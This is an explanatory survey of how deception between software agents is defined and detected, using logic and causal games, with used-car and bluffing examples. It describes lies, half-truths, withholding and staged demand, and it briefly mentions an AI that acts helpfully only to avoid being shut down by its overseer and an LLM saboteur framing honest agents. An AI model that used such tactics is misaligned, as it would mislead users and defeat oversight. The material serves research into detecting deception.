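# Modelling and detecting deception in software agents

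## What counts as deception between software agents

A software agent is a program that pursues goals on someone's behalf without that person directing each step. A multi-agent system is a set of such programs that interact, such as the bidders in an automated auction. One agent deceives another when, to reach its own goal, it intentionally leads the other to form or keep a belief that the deceiver thinks is false. The target is the agent whose belief the deceiver wants to shape. The detector is the agent or program that judges whether deception is taking place, and the target often has to do this itself.

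### Beliefs, desires and intentions

That definition describes programs as if they had minds, which needs some defence. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, a survey of the field, start from a weaker notion that uses no mental terms. An agent in this sense works without direct human intervention, exchanges messages with other agents, responds to changes around it, and takes the initiative towards its goals. Many researchers also describe agents in terms of belief and intention. Wooldridge and Jennings respond to the objection that this is mere anthropomorphism by saying that it depends on how useful the description is. We can coherently describe a light switch as an agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want current, but we understand the switch well enough without that. With a large negotiating program, "it believes the buyer is in a hurry" may be the shortest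 accurate description available.

Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, describe agents in terms of three attitudes, which are beliefs, desires and intentions. Beliefs are the agent's stored information about the state of the world. They may be held in a variable, a database or a set of logical sentences, and they may be wrong. Desires are the agent's objectives, with their priorities, and they may conflict. Intentions are the course of action the agent has currently settled on.

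Some decision theorists thought the third component, intention, was redundant because an agent could always work out its best action again from the other two. Rao and Georgeff reply with the example of an air-traffic system, then being tested at Sydney airport, that put arriving aircraft in order. The wind could change while the program was still computing a landing sequence. Recomputing at every change would use up the time available for acting, but following the old sequence might miss the objective. The program therefore stored its chosen plan and reconsidered it only when something significant happened.

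Deception requires the deceiver to have a belief, a desire that the target's false belief would serve, and an intention to bring that false belief about. Without the first, a false report may be an honest error by an agent that believes what it says. If the agent has no intention to create the false belief, the target has merely drawn a wrong conclusion by itself.

### The sincerity assumption

Agents from different designers need a shared agent communication language, which defines the types of message and what each one means. Several early languages built in the sincerity assumption, that agents say only what they believe. Wooldridge and Jennings call this "veracity" and list it next to "benevolence", the assumption that agents have no conflicting goals.

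The assumption is clear in the standard that FIPA (2002), the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, published for companies and universities building such systems. An agent may send an "inform" message only if it believes the content, intends the receiver to believe it too, and does not already think the receiver knows whether it is true. The receiver may then conclude that the sender believes the content and wants it believed. Whether the receiver also believes it depends on how far it trusts the sender's sincerity and reliability. An agent that lies in an "inform" message violates the definition of that message type, and the standard defines no other type for lying.

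There were decent reasons for this. Philosophers of language had long treated an assertion as a commitment to believing what one asserts, and the assumption gives a message a definite meaning that other agents can plan with. If an "inform" always carries the sender's belief, an agent that wants to know what another believes only has to ask. FIPA also took much of its language from Arcol, which France Télécom had developed for programs that converse with a user. A program that serves one user, and has no interests against that user, has little to lie about. (KQML, an older language from a US defence research programme, made no specific demand for sincerity.)

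Those conditions do not hold in a market, where agents belong to different owners and a higher price benefits the seller at the buyer's expense. Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2014), in *A Formal Account of Dishonesty*, repeat an older complaint that Arcol is unusable wherever sincerity cannot be assumed, including in electronic commerce and any kind of negotiation. The rule is also hard to enforce. Most programs contain no data structure labelled "beliefs", and a competitor will not open its code for inspection, so an outsider usually cannot establish whether a false "inform" broke the rule or was a mistake.

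An agent designed on the assumption that no one will try to deceive it is vulnerable when that assumption fails. Sarkadi, in *Deception* (2018), uses "unknown unknown" for the situation of a target that is unaware that anyone might want to deceive it. Such a target is worse off than an uncertain one, which can at least look for evidence.

### Why well-meaning designers might build deceivers

FIPA notes one exception in a footnote to its standard. An agent might have reason not to be sincere when it has confidential information to protect, but the specification does not cover such cases. Castelfranchi focuses on them in *Why Computers Will (Necessarily) Deceive Us and Each Other*. He expected fraudulent agents, but he also argued that people would build deceptive agents for good reasons. The argument appeared in a journal as *Artificial liars* (2000).

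His first case is the confidential database. When an unauthorised user asks about a secret project, a refusal can reveal that there is something to hide. Database designers therefore already had multi-level security, a technique that includes deliberately wrong answers and cover stories. The reasoning seems sound even for a designer who dislikes lying, because if refusing to answer leaks the secret, only a false answer keeps it.

 

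That sentence was garbled. It should read: "The reasoning holds even for a designer who dislikes lying, because if staying silent would reveal the secret, only a false answer can protect it."

The auction case is weaker. Castelfranchi argues that ordinary bargaining has to be deceptive because nobody wants their agent to bid the full value of a good that it might get for less. But a low bid is an offer, not a statement of what the good is worth to the bidder, and a seller that expects low opening bids draws no false conclusion from one. A low bid becomes deceptive when the bidder intends the seller to conclude that it cannot pay more. Some auction rules also remove the motive to underbid, because a bidder gains nothing by understating a good's value if the winner pays only the runner-up's bid. Castelfranchi also asks which protocols would reduce the incentive to lie, so his claim that bargaining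 is "necessarily" deceptive is probably too strong.

His third case is a personal assistant that misleads its user to protect the user's interests against their short-term preferences. He notes that doctors can be reticent about a drug's side effects to avoid discouraging the patient, but he leaves open whether software should do the same. The case helps clarify that a goal "of the deceiver's own" means any goal the agent is pursuing, which can include the target's good health.

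### One question about a used car

Suppose a buyer agent asks a seller agent, "Did this car ever have an accident?" The seller's goal is to get a high price. Its belief about the car and the answer it sends can combine in several ways.

| Kind | What the seller believes | What it sends |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | The car crashed | "No accidents" |
| Bullshit | Nothing either way; it has no records | "No accidents" |
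| Honest error | The car never crashed (its records are wrong) | "No accidents" |
| Withholding | The car crashed | The price and mileage, and nothing about accidents |
| Half-truth | The car crashed | "It passed its inspection last month", which is true |

The first three messages are identical, so a buyer that looks only at the words cannot tell them apart. The honest error is false but innocent. The half-truth is true, but it is deceptive if the seller expects the buyer to infer that the car is undamaged and the buyer does so. *On the art of deception: How to lie while saying the truth* (Vincent and Castelfranchi, 1981) proposed a taxonomy of such acts.

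Sakama and colleagues define a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and intends the hearer to believe, which excludes jokes and metaphors. Under this definition, a true statement can be a lie. If the seller has mixed up the files of two cars, it may wrongly believe that this one crashed and lie by answering "No accidents". A common dictionary definition that requires the statement to be false would not count this answer as a lie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* finds numerous problems with that dictionary definition and reports that no definition of lying is universally accepted.

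The seller's lie counts as deception only if the buyer believes it. If the buyer already has the repair invoice, they won't believe the lie, and the seller has only attempted to deceive them.

Bullshit, a statement whose speaker believes neither it nor its negation, is hard to classify. Sakama and colleagues distinguish a consultant paid by the hour, who does not care which advice the client believes, from a salesperson on commission who praises a product without knowing anything about it. They count the salesperson's claim as deception if the customer believes it. Yet the seller with no records does not believe that "No accidents" is false, so strictly it has not deceived the buyer about the crash. It has, however, let the buyer think that the answer rests on knowledge, which the seller knows is false.

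Whether withholding information counts as deception depends on what the buyer would otherwise assume. A seller that stays silent about the crash deceives a buyer that takes silence for a clean history, because the seller intentionally lets the buyer keep a false belief. The seller usually deceives nobody by keeping quiet about the lowest price it would accept, since no buyer expects to hear it. Sakama and colleagues distinguish both cases from concealing, where an agent acts to stop the other from finding out, for instance by deleting the repair record from a shared listing.

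An agent can also deceive without stating anything. Sarkadi gives the example of a person who hates tea but drinks it every day in front of a friend, so that the friend reasonably concludes that they like it. A seller could similarly have a second agent query its listing every few minutes to create the appearance of demand.

### What each agent thinks the other believes

The half-truth works only if the seller has some idea of how the buyer reasons. A theory of mind is an agent's model of what another agent believes and wants. In the seller's first-order theory of mind there are entries such as "the buyer believes the car is undamaged". A second-order entry would be "the buyer believes that I believe the car is undamaged". (The philosopher Daniel Dennett's grades, which Wooldridge and Jennings report, count differently: an agent with beliefs about beliefs is already a "second-order intentional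 system", so first-order theory of mind is enough to qualify.)

The seller needs only first-order reasoning to choose the remark about the inspection, because it only has to expect the buyer to infer "undamaged" from "passed its inspection". The flat lie, "No accidents", can require second-order reasoning, because a buyer that thinks the seller has never seen the car's history will give the claim little weight. A careful seller therefore first mentions that it holds the full service file, to change what the buyer believes about the seller's beliefs.

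An agent capable of second-order reasoning can deceive even by telling the complete truth. For example, a seller might have a red car that crashed and a blue one that did not, and know that the buyer thinks it is a liar. If the seller truthfully reports that the red car crashed, the buyer concludes that it is trying to hold back the better car, and buys the red one.

The buyer can use the same tools. Whether the seller believed its own answer is a first-order question, and it separates a lie from an honest error. A second-order buyer can test the seller by getting the accident record from a registry, then asking about accidents without revealing that it has the record. The test works only while the seller believes that the buyer has not seen the record.

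Sarkadi holds that an agent needs a theory of mind both to deceive and to detect deception, but not to lie. The claim about detection seems right only if detecting deception includes telling it apart from honest error. A buyer that checks every answer against a registry will catch false reports without any model of the seller, but it will also wrongly accuse honest sellers whose records are out of date.

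### Four tasks for the designer

Building the buyer agent starts with representing deception. The program must be able to store "the seller believes the car crashed" alongside "the seller sent 'No accidents'" without treating the two as a contradiction in its own beliefs. Both logical sentences and belief networks, which attach probabilities to uncertain propositions, can do this.

The next task is to predict deception before any message arrives. This means using what the seller probably knows and what it earns from a sale to work out whether it would gain from lying, and which lie this buyer would be likely to believe.

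Detection starts once the buyer receives the answer. The buyer compares the answer with its other evidence, often very little, and has to decide whether it is a lie, bullshit, an honest error or the truth.

The buyer can then respond by walking away, paying for an independent inspection, lowering its offer, asking another question or warning other buyers. The sensible choice depends on how strongly it suspects deception and how much harm a false alarm would do.

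## Defining lies and other dishonesty in logic

To judge the seller, the buyer agent has to distinguish whether the car crashed, whether the seller believes that it crashed, and what the seller said. Ordinary propositional logic has only plain sentences combined using words such as "and" and "not", so it cannot attach a sentence to the agent that believes or asserts it. Modal logic adds operators that do this, which logicians usually explain with possible worlds.

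### Possible worlds

Suppose a seller and a buyer agree by telephone to toss a coin to decide who pays for delivery. The seller tosses the coin and sees tails, but the buyer can't see the coin. A possible world is a complete way things could be. Two are enough for this example, a heads world and a tails world, and the tails world is the actual one.

From each world, every agent has arrows to the worlds that it considers possible there. An agent believes a sentence if the sentence is true in all the worlds that its arrows reach. In the tails world the buyer has arrows to both worlds, so it believes neither "heads" nor "tails". The seller has a single arrow, which leads from the tails world back to itself, so the seller believes "tails". (In the heads world, the seller's single arrow likewise leads back to the heads world.)

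We find what one agent believes about another's beliefs by following the first agent's arrows and then the second's. In each world that the buyer's arrows lead to, the seller's only arrow leads back to that same world, so the buyer believes that the seller has the right answer but can't tell which answer it is. An agent can hold a false belief only if none of its arrows from the actual world lead back to it.

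Conditions on the arrows correspond to axioms about belief. The usual package goes by the name KD45, after the labels of its four axioms.

| Axiom | What it means for the agent | Condition on its arrows |
|---|---|---|
| K | If it believes p, and believes that p implies q, it believes q | None |
| D | It never believes a contradiction | At least one arrow leads out of every world |
| 4 | If it believes p, it believes that it believes p | If arrows lead from u to v and from v to w, one leads from u to w |
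| 5 | If it does not believe p, it believes that it does not | If arrows lead from u to v and from u to w, one leads from v to w |

KD45 leaves out the axiom that whatever an agent believes is true. Logicians include that axiom when they model knowledge, but if it applied to belief, no agent could be deceived.

### Belief, intention and communication

Sakama and colleagues use three operators, each with its own arrows. With s for the seller and b for the buyer, $B_s p$ means that the seller believes p, $I_s p$ that the seller intends p, and $C_{sb}\, p$ that the seller communicates p to the buyer, in words or by any other means. The buyer receives a message the moment the seller sends it, but need not believe it. The operators can be stacked, so $I_s B_b p$ means that the seller intends the buyer to believe p.

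Belief obeys KD45. Intention and communication obey only K and D, so an agent never intends or communicates a contradiction, and anything that follows logically from a message counts as part of the message. Further axioms link the operators, so that an agent always has a correct belief about whether it intends something and whether it communicates something. An agent also intends to communicate whatever it communicates, and intends not to communicate whatever it leaves out.

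These linking axioms rule out accidents. A program that leaked its lowest price through a badly configured log would count as having intended to leak it, and a seller that never thought about the tyres as having intended not to mention them. These results are odd, but they matter less for lies, which speakers tell on purpose.

### The formulas

In the table, p and q stand for any sentences, $\neg$ means "not" and $\wedge$ means "and".

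| Kind | Formula |
|---|---|
| Sincere communication | $C_{sb}\,p \wedge B_s p$ |
| Bare lie | $C_{sb}\,p \wedge B_s \neg p$ |
| Intentional lie | $C_{sb}\,p \wedge B_s \neg p \wedge I_s B_b p$ |
| Bullshit | $C_{sb}\,p \wedge \neg B_s p \wedge \neg B_s \neg p$ |
| Withholding p | $\neg C_{sb}\,p \wedge B_s p \wedge I_s \neg B_b p$ |
| Half-truth q, suggesting p | $C_{sb}\,q \wedge B_s q \wedge I_s B_b q \wedge \neg B_s B_b p \wedge B_s B_b (q \rightarrow p) \wedge B_s \neg p \wedge \neg C_{sb} \neg p \wedge I_s B_b p$ |

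A seller who communicates p is sincere if they believe p and lying if they believe p is false. Sakama and colleagues call this a "lie" only if it is intentional, meaning that the seller also wants the buyer to believe p.

They also allow for a liar with a slightly different aim. Suppose a crime boss has found out that one of his men is an undercover FBI agent, and tells that man that there are no informants in the organisation. The agent knows this is false, so the boss can only hope the agent will believe that the boss believes it. The last conjunct therefore becomes $I_s B_b B_s p$.

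The two negated conjuncts in the bullshit formula mean that the seller has no opinion on p. The formula has no conjunct for intention, because a bullshitter may not care whether the buyer believes p. Adding $I_s B_b p$ gives intentional bullshit. Sakama and colleagues prove that if the seller communicates p and intends the buyer to believe it, the message must be sincere, a lie or intentional bullshit.

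Two statements that are each bullshit can together be a lie. Suppose a seller knows that one of two cars crashed but has no idea which. If it says "no accidents" about each car, each statement is bullshit. But the seller believes that the statements cannot both be true, so together they are a lie if it wants the buyer to believe both.

A seller withholds p when it believes p, does not communicate it, and intends the buyer not to believe it. This formula is too broad to pick out misconduct. It fits both a seller that hides a crash and one that keeps quiet about the lowest price it would accept. The reason, as Sakama and colleagues acknowledge, is that their logic has no operators for expectations, promises or obligations.

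The half-truth has the longest formula. Let q be "the car passed its inspection" and p be "the car never crashed". The first three conjuncts make the remark about the inspection sincere and intentional. The seller does not think the buyer already believes that the car never crashed ($\neg B_s B_b p$), but it expects the buyer to infer this from the inspection ($B_s B_b (q \rightarrow p)$). The seller believes that the car crashed ($B_s \neg p$), does not mention the crash ($\neg C_{sb} \neg p$), and wants the buyer to conclude that it never did ($I_s B_b p$), so every half-truth also involves withholding.

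### Two things nobody can sincerely assert

Under these axioms, no agent can sincerely assert both a sentence and its negation. If the seller did so, sincerity would imply $B_s p$ and $B_s \neg p$. By K, the seller would then believe "p and not p", which D rules out.

Sakama and colleagues prove this differently. Someone who communicates both p and "not p" communicates a contradiction, which D also rules out for communication. The proof doesn't use the seller's beliefs, so it also applies to liars, and nobody in this logic can lie about both p and "not p". Real liars often contradict themselves, but the logic excludes this because it doesn't represent time. Modelling a seller that claims "no accidents" on Monday and "one small accident" on Tuesday therefore requires two separate models.

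The other result concerns sentences of the form "p, but I do not believe p", known as Moore sentences after the philosopher G. E. Moore. Suppose the seller sincerely asserts "The car is sound, but I do not believe that it is sound."

1. By sincerity, the seller believes the whole sentence: $B_s(p \wedge \neg B_s p)$.
2. It therefore believes each half: $B_s p$ and $B_s \neg B_s p$.
3. By axiom 4, it follows from $B_s p$ that the seller believes that it believes p: $B_s B_s p$.
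4. The seller now believes both "I believe p" and "I do not believe p", which D forbids.

The sentence can still be true, because the car may be sound while the seller thinks otherwise, and a mechanic could sincerely say so. Only the seller cannot believe it, so *Eventual and Strong Eventual Notions in Public Announcements* (2026) calls such sentences "unbelievable" under KD45.

### When dishonesty becomes deception

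All the formulas so far depend only on what the speaker believes, intends and does. Deception also needs an effect on the target. Sakama and colleagues add a symbol for it, $\Rightarrow$, where $x \Rightarrow y$ means that y is a consequence of x and that both are true. Deception by lying is then

$$\mathit{LIE}_{sb}(p) \Rightarrow B_b p,$$

which means that the seller lies to the buyer about p and the buyer believes p as a result. Intentional bullshit gives deception in the same way. A half-truth deceives if it leads the buyer to believe the suggested conclusion, and withholding p deceives if it leads the buyer to believe "not p". The definition also covers a buyer that believed p already and goes on believing it because of the lie.

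Sakama and colleagues criticise an earlier definition by O'Neill because it does not require the seller to cause the buyer's belief. Under that definition, the seller deceives the buyer if the buyer holds a belief that the seller thinks is false and wants the buyer to hold. The seller would therefore count as having deceived the buyer even if the buyer got the belief from a newspaper.

But their own clause for withholding has a gap. It requires only that the seller intends the buyer not to believe that the car crashed. If the buyer then concludes that the car never crashed, the formula counts this as deception, even if the seller merely wanted to leave the buyer uninformed. They describe the symbol $\Rightarrow$ only informally, whereas the later causal definitions of deception specify in much more detail when one agent's act changes another's belief.

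Sakama and colleagues also recommend an order of preference for dishonest agents. An agent should prefer a half-truth to withholding information, withholding to bullshit, and bullshit to lying, as long as the preferred option would achieve its objective. If it does lie, it should tell the smallest lie that works. If sellers follow these maxims, a buyer that catches one in a half-truth can perhaps still trust it not to lie, whereas a seller caught lying may use any form of dishonesty. I doubt a buyer should rely on this, since a seller has no reason to follow the maxims when a lie is more profitable.

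### Why bullshit is separate from lying

Caminada's *Truth, Lies and Bullshit* separates bullshit from lies because they have different causes and requirements. A liar must know the truth to say the opposite, whereas a bullshitter needs no knowledge of the subject.

Different kinds of dishonesty have different causes, so changing how advisers are paid replaces one kind with another. A financial adviser who earns commission on one product wants clients to believe in that product, and so has a reason to lie or, more probably, to mislead them with true statements. An adviser who charges by the hour has no such bias, and might as well tell the truth if they know it. But expertise is hard to acquire, and clients who need advice can seldom judge its quality, so this adviser can save effort by merely appearing to know.

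Caminada suggests that the client test the adviser on a small part of the subject that the client knows well. An adviser who expects this will prepare for the questions clients are most likely to ask.

Caminada's first formulas use knowledge where Sakama and colleagues use belief, so some honest errors count as bullshit. In these formulas, a bullshitter asserts p while knowing neither p nor "not p". Suppose a seller says that a car never crashed because its records wrongly show a clean history. The seller does not know that the car never crashed, because that is false, and does not know that the car crashed, because it believes the opposite.

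A second version in the same paper avoids this. In this version, an agent knows a claim to the extent that it can defend the claim against objections. For example, Alex thinks a bank is close to bankruptcy because of its mortgage investments. Bob agrees, but he has also heard the finance minister promise a rescue and can explain why the state could not afford one. Alex's claim is closer to bullshit than Bob's, whether or not the bank fails. This version is also practical because a buyer can question a seller without access to the truth.

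### What a lie does to the hearer

The logic of Sakama and colleagues does not describe how the buyer's beliefs change when a message arrives. Dynamic epistemic logic does, by treating each message as an operation that turns one set of worlds and arrows into another. Van Ditmarsch (2011) applies it to lying in *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders*. He leaves out the speaker's intention, so a lie requires only that the speaker believes the opposite of what it says.

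In the coin example, the coin landed tails, but the seller says "heads". Under van Ditmarsch's basic rule, the speaker keeps all its arrows, while the hearer loses every arrow to a world in which the speaker does not believe the message. The seller believes "tails" in the tails world, so the buyer loses its arrows to that world. The buyer's remaining arrow from the tails world leads to the heads world. The buyer now believes "heads" and believes that the seller does too, although the seller still believes "tails".

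Older logics of public announcement delete every world in which the announcement is false. This works for true announcements, but a lie would delete the actual world, so the rule deletes arrows instead.

This credulous buyer ends up with inconsistent beliefs if it already believes the opposite of what the seller says. Suppose it overheard the seller's colleague call out "Tails!" and believed it. In the tails world, its only arrow then leads back to the tails world. When the seller says "heads", the rule removes that arrow and the buyer has none left. An agent believes whatever is true in all the worlds its arrows reach. If they reach no worlds, every sentence meets this condition, so the buyer believes both that the coin shows heads and that it shows tails, along with every other sentence, and axiom D no longer holds.

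A truthful message can do the same damage. If the buyer had wrongly believed "heads" and the seller had honestly said "tails", the buyer would also have lost its last arrow. Both failures happen because the buyer accepts new information without giving up any old belief.

A sceptical buyer first checks whether it already believes the opposite of what the seller says. If it has no view on the coin, it accepts "heads" just as the credulous buyer does. If it believes "tails", it keeps that belief. In this example it also believes that the seller saw the coin correctly, so it concludes that the seller is lying. It could not conclude this if it thought the seller might have misread the coin. Van Ditmarsch points out that a hearer with KD45 beliefs cannot reliably distinguish a lie from a mistake, because the hearer may be wrong about both the coin and the seller's beliefs. A sceptical buyer that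 starts with a false belief will also reject every honest correction.

A belief-revising buyer ranks the worlds by how plausible it finds them. It believes what is true in the most plausible worlds, and knows what is true in all the worlds it has not ruled out. After overhearing "Tails!", it ranks the tails world first but does not rule out the heads world. When the seller says "heads", the buyer considers an honest report the most plausible explanation, followed by a bluff and then a lie. This ranking of explanations takes priority over its earlier ranking of worlds, so the heads world moves to the top. The buyer now believes "heads", its beliefs are consistent, and it can change its mind again. If it had seen the coin itself, it would have ruled out the heads world and the lie would have failed.

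This buyer's weakness is that the latest message always overrides earlier ones, so a seller that says "heads", then "tails", then "heads" again changes the buyer's belief each time. Van Ditmarsch himself acknowledges that the hearer does not adapt its strategy after catching a lie, and that it believes a message either completely or not at all.

Hearers can detect lies better when everyone knows the rules of the situation. In a puzzle that van Ditmarsch analyses, Anne has the number 2 and Bill has the number 3. Each knows only their own number and that the two numbers are consecutive. If Anne opens with "I know your number", Bill can tell that she is lying, because he knows that she has 2 or 4 and that she could not work out his number from either.

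Now suppose that Anne truthfully says "I do not know your number", and Bill lies that he knows hers. Anne thinks that he has 1 or 3. Her statement has ruled out that she has 0, so if Bill had 1, he would know that she has 2, but if he had 3, he would still be unsure. She concludes that he has 1 and announces that she knows his number, which is an honest error. Bill's claim was a lie when he made it, but Anne's reply makes it true, because he can now work out that she has 2. If she had 4, she would have known that he was lying.

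*Classification of σ-validity in iterated announcements* (2026) reports a definition by Ågotnes, van Ditmarsch and Wang, who call a sentence a "true lie" if announcing it makes it true whenever it was false. A plain claim about a coin can never be a true lie, because saying "heads" does not change which side is up.

*The Dynamic Turn in Paraconsistency* (Ongaratto and van Ditmarsch, 2026) offers a newer remedy for the buyer that ends up believing everything. It uses a logic in which a sentence may be true, false or both, and a contradiction does not imply every other sentence. In the coin example, this adds a third world, where "heads" is both true and false. A buyer that hears "heads" and then "tails" keeps its arrow to this world, so it has conflicting information about the coin but draws no conclusions about unrelated matters. If the seller then shows the coin, a further update can remove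 the conflict. The approach suits databases that receive inconsistent reports, but it does not always help to identify liars. In one variant the speaker ends up with no arrows, and Ongaratto and van Ditmarsch concede that this variant cannot distinguish a lie from an error or a random malfunction.

### Honest errors that come to light

*Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (Icard, Bourgne and colleagues, 2026) classifies statements by whether the speaker believes them and whether they are true. One of its four types, the "erroneous lie", covers the seller that mixed up two cars' files and lied with a true answer. The scheme is coarser than that of Sakama and colleagues because it leaves out the intention to deceive and puts every statement that the speaker does not believe into one "dishonest" category, without separating bullshit from lies.

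A follow-up, *Honest but Wrong* (Icard, Bourgne and colleagues, 2026), deals with honest statements that turn out to be false. In one example, a legal assistant tells a client that the deadline for an appeal is 30 days, and then learns that it is 15. Icard, Bourgne and colleagues prove that a duty of honesty that applies only at the moment of speaking never requires the assistant to correct the error, because the original statement was honest when made and silence adds no dishonest statement. They therefore add a duty of persistent honesty, which requires a speaker to correct a statement it no longer believes if it thinks the hearer still finds the statement credible.

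This duty goes further than the formula for withholding. If the assistant keeps quiet so that the client will not find out, it is withholding information in the sense of Sakama and colleagues. If it just doesn't bother to write again, it has no such intention, so the formula does not apply, but the client still misses the deadline. Icard and colleagues also compare the duty with a rule that judges acts only by their consequences. That rule requires the correction only until the appeal deadline passes.

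### Agents that reason perfectly

Agents reason perfectly in all the possible-worlds models above, though in the three-valued model they do so within its weaker logic. Axiom K and the rule that agents believe every theorem together imply that an agent believes all the logical consequences of its beliefs. Philosophers call this logical omniscience. Sakama and colleagues admit that it is unrealistic but do not solve the problem.

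Logical omniscience, the assumption that agents believe everything that follows from their beliefs, harms a theory of deception more than most theories because many deceptions exploit the limits of the target's reasoning. Suppose the seller sends the buyer a 300-page service file from which a patient reader could deduce that the car crashed. In this logic, a message includes everything that follows from it, so the seller has communicated the crash and cannot be withholding it. If the buyer believes the file, it also believes that the car crashed. The logic therefore cannot represent the old trick of burying a fact in paperwork.

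These models also cannot represent lies about logic and mathematics. Every agent believes every theorem, so nobody can lie by asserting one, and nobody can communicate a logical contradiction at all. The models therefore exclude an agent that claims to have found a delivery schedule meeting all of a customer's constraints when the constraints contradict one another. They also exclude a liar that loses track of its own story, because agents in these models always notice their own inconsistencies. Van Ditmarsch notes that remembering whom one has told what takes real effort, which his logics do not include.

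### A definition is not a test

To apply the formula for a lie, a buyer would have to establish that the seller communicated p, believed "not p", and intended the buyer to believe p. The buyer can observe only the message. The proof shows that an intentional assertion must be sincere, a lie or intentional bullshit, but it gives the buyer no way to determine which of the three a message is. Sakama and colleagues say explicitly that they do not deal with detection. Agent programs that implement these categories have to obtain their beliefs about the seller from another source.

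The same problem makes FIPA's rule for "inform" messages hard to enforce. Icard and colleagues report that some researchers responded by defining messages through public commitments instead. A seller that says "No accidents" then commits itself to that claim, and the buyer can hold the seller to it without knowing what the seller believed. This makes a breach easier to prove, but it doesn't distinguish a lie from an honest mistake.

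*Modal Logic Neural Networks* (2025) moves partway from defining dishonesty to testing for it. In one experiment, six agents running on the same large language model negotiated over a $50,000 budget for twelve rounds, and one of them was a saboteur. A neural network used a belief operator to learn how much each agent should trust each of the others, and reduced trust in agents whose positions were inconsistent. When the saboteur inserted text designed to frame an honest agent, this method identified the saboteur in all 15 runs, compared with 5 of 15 for a language model acting as judge. The framing failed because the text counted only towards the score of the agent that wrote it.

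The method measures whether an agent's statements are coherent, which an outsider can observe, but it does not establish what the agent believes. A saboteur with a consistent false story could therefore keep its trust score, while an honest agent that changed its mind might have its score lowered.

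## Defining deception by cause and effect for learned agents

Training a neural network adjusts its many numerical weights until the agent earns high rewards. The trained network contains no readable list of beliefs or intentions, so logical definitions of lying, which rely on them, cannot be applied. *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) instead defines belief and intention by what an agent does and what it would do if circumstances were different. Following a philosophical definition, it then defines deception as intentionally causing a false belief that the deceiver does not believe to be true.

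### Structural causal games

A structural causal game is a diagram that shows which variables in a game affect which others. Chance variables describe the world, such as whether a car crashed. Decision variables are the agents' choices, and utility variables are their payoffs. A solid arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends on the first. A dotted arrow from a variable to a decision means that the agent observes that variable before choosing.

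Each agent picks the policy with the highest expected payoff, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions based on what the agent observes. The analysis usually starts from a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own.

All the randomness comes from background variables. Once these and the policies are fixed, every other variable has one value, so an analyst can change one thing and work out what else would have changed. Such a change, called an intervention, replaces the rule behind one variable and leaves the other rules alone, for example by making the buyer buy regardless of what the seller says. An analyst can also add a dotted arrow, which gives an agent knowledge that it lacked.

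### A bluff, clause by clause

Ward and colleagues' main example is a war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. The signaller knows its type, but the target does not. The signaller defends or retreats, and the target sees this before deciding whether to attack. The target earns 1 for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone, and otherwise nothing. The signaller earns 2 if it is not attacked, plus 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak.

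| Signaller's payoff | Defends, not attacked | Defends, attacked | Retreats, not attacked | Retreats, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Weak | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

In one equilibrium, the signaller always defends, and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak signaller therefore bluffs successfully by defending.

Under this definition, an agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it knew the proposition was true and would have acted differently had it known the proposition was false. To test what the target believes, we add a dotted arrow that lets it see the signaller's type. The target then attacks weak signallers and leaves strong ones alone. In the original game it never attacks, so it treats every signaller as it would treat one it knew to be strong. The target therefore believes that the signaller is strong, and this belief is false when the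 signaller is weak.

An agent intends an effect if the effect was its reason for acting. We can test this by guaranteeing the effect and checking whether the agent would still act the same way. A signaller that always defends, bluffing when weak, earns 2.9 on average. The honest policy of retreating when weak earns 2.8, because the target attacks. If an intervention stops the target from ever attacking, the honest policy earns 3.0 and the signaller no longer has a reason to bluff, so it was bluffing to prevent the attack.

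The signaller S deceives the target T about a proposition $\phi$ if

1. S intends to bring about T's decision,
2. T believes $\phi$, and $\phi$ is false, and
3. S does not believe $\phi$.

Here $\phi$ is "the signaller is strong". The third clause holds because the signaller defends whatever its type, so it would have acted the same way had it known that $\phi$ was false.

By the same test, the signaller does not believe that it is weak either, because its behaviour doesn't respond to its type, even though it observed its type at the start. A logician who took these belief ascriptions at face value would have to call the bluff bullshit rather than a lie. The third clause is also weaker than requiring the deceiver to think the belief false, so it covers the seller with no records who says "No accidents".

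### Changing one clause at a time

Suppose a weak signaller also likes defending, and gets its extra point by doing so. Always defending now earns 3.0. The honest policy would earn only 2.9 even if a weak signaller were guaranteed not to be attacked, so the signaller no longer defends in order to prevent an attack. The target is just as wrong as before, but its error is now a side effect, so the first clause fails.

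In Ward and colleagues' example of unintended misleading, one submarine honestly signals the location of mines to another, but noise corrupts the message and the receiver forms a false belief. The sender wanted to influence the receiver's course, but not in the way the false belief does.

An example of an honest error is a tennis umpire whose view of the ball is 99% accurate, and who mistakenly believes a ball was in and calls it in. The umpire intends the player to accept the call, so the first two clauses of the definition hold, but the third fails because the umpire believes the call.

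The first version of the definition, in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022), had no clauses about belief or intention and covered only an "incentive to deceive". Roughly, one agent has this incentive if it gains by influencing another's decision, the influence would vanish if the other could see the truth, and the other would then decide differently. In the paper's example, an AI system may or may not share its overseer's goals, but it always behaves helpfully because it loses 10 points if the overseer shuts it down. Under this definition, an AI system also has an incentive to deceive if it misleads someone as a side effect of pursuing accurate predictions, or if it blocks access to information it does not have itself. Ward and colleagues defended this breadth as a suitably high standard for safety-critical uses, but a designer cannot use the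 definition to distinguish an agent that misleads deliberately from an honest but clumsy one.

The 2023 clauses also have a gap, because none of them ties the target's false belief to anything the signaller did. Suppose a buyer has read in an old advertisement that a car never crashed, and a seller with no records offers a discount to close the sale. The seller intends the purchase, the buyer has a false belief that matters to the purchase, and the seller has no view on the crash. All three clauses hold, yet the seller did nothing to create or maintain the belief. Sakama and colleagues found the same fault in O'Neill's logical definition. Ward and colleagues say their second clause means that the target "is in fact caused" to have the false belief, so they evidently intend a causal link, but the clause as written doesn't include one.

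### Tests on trained agents

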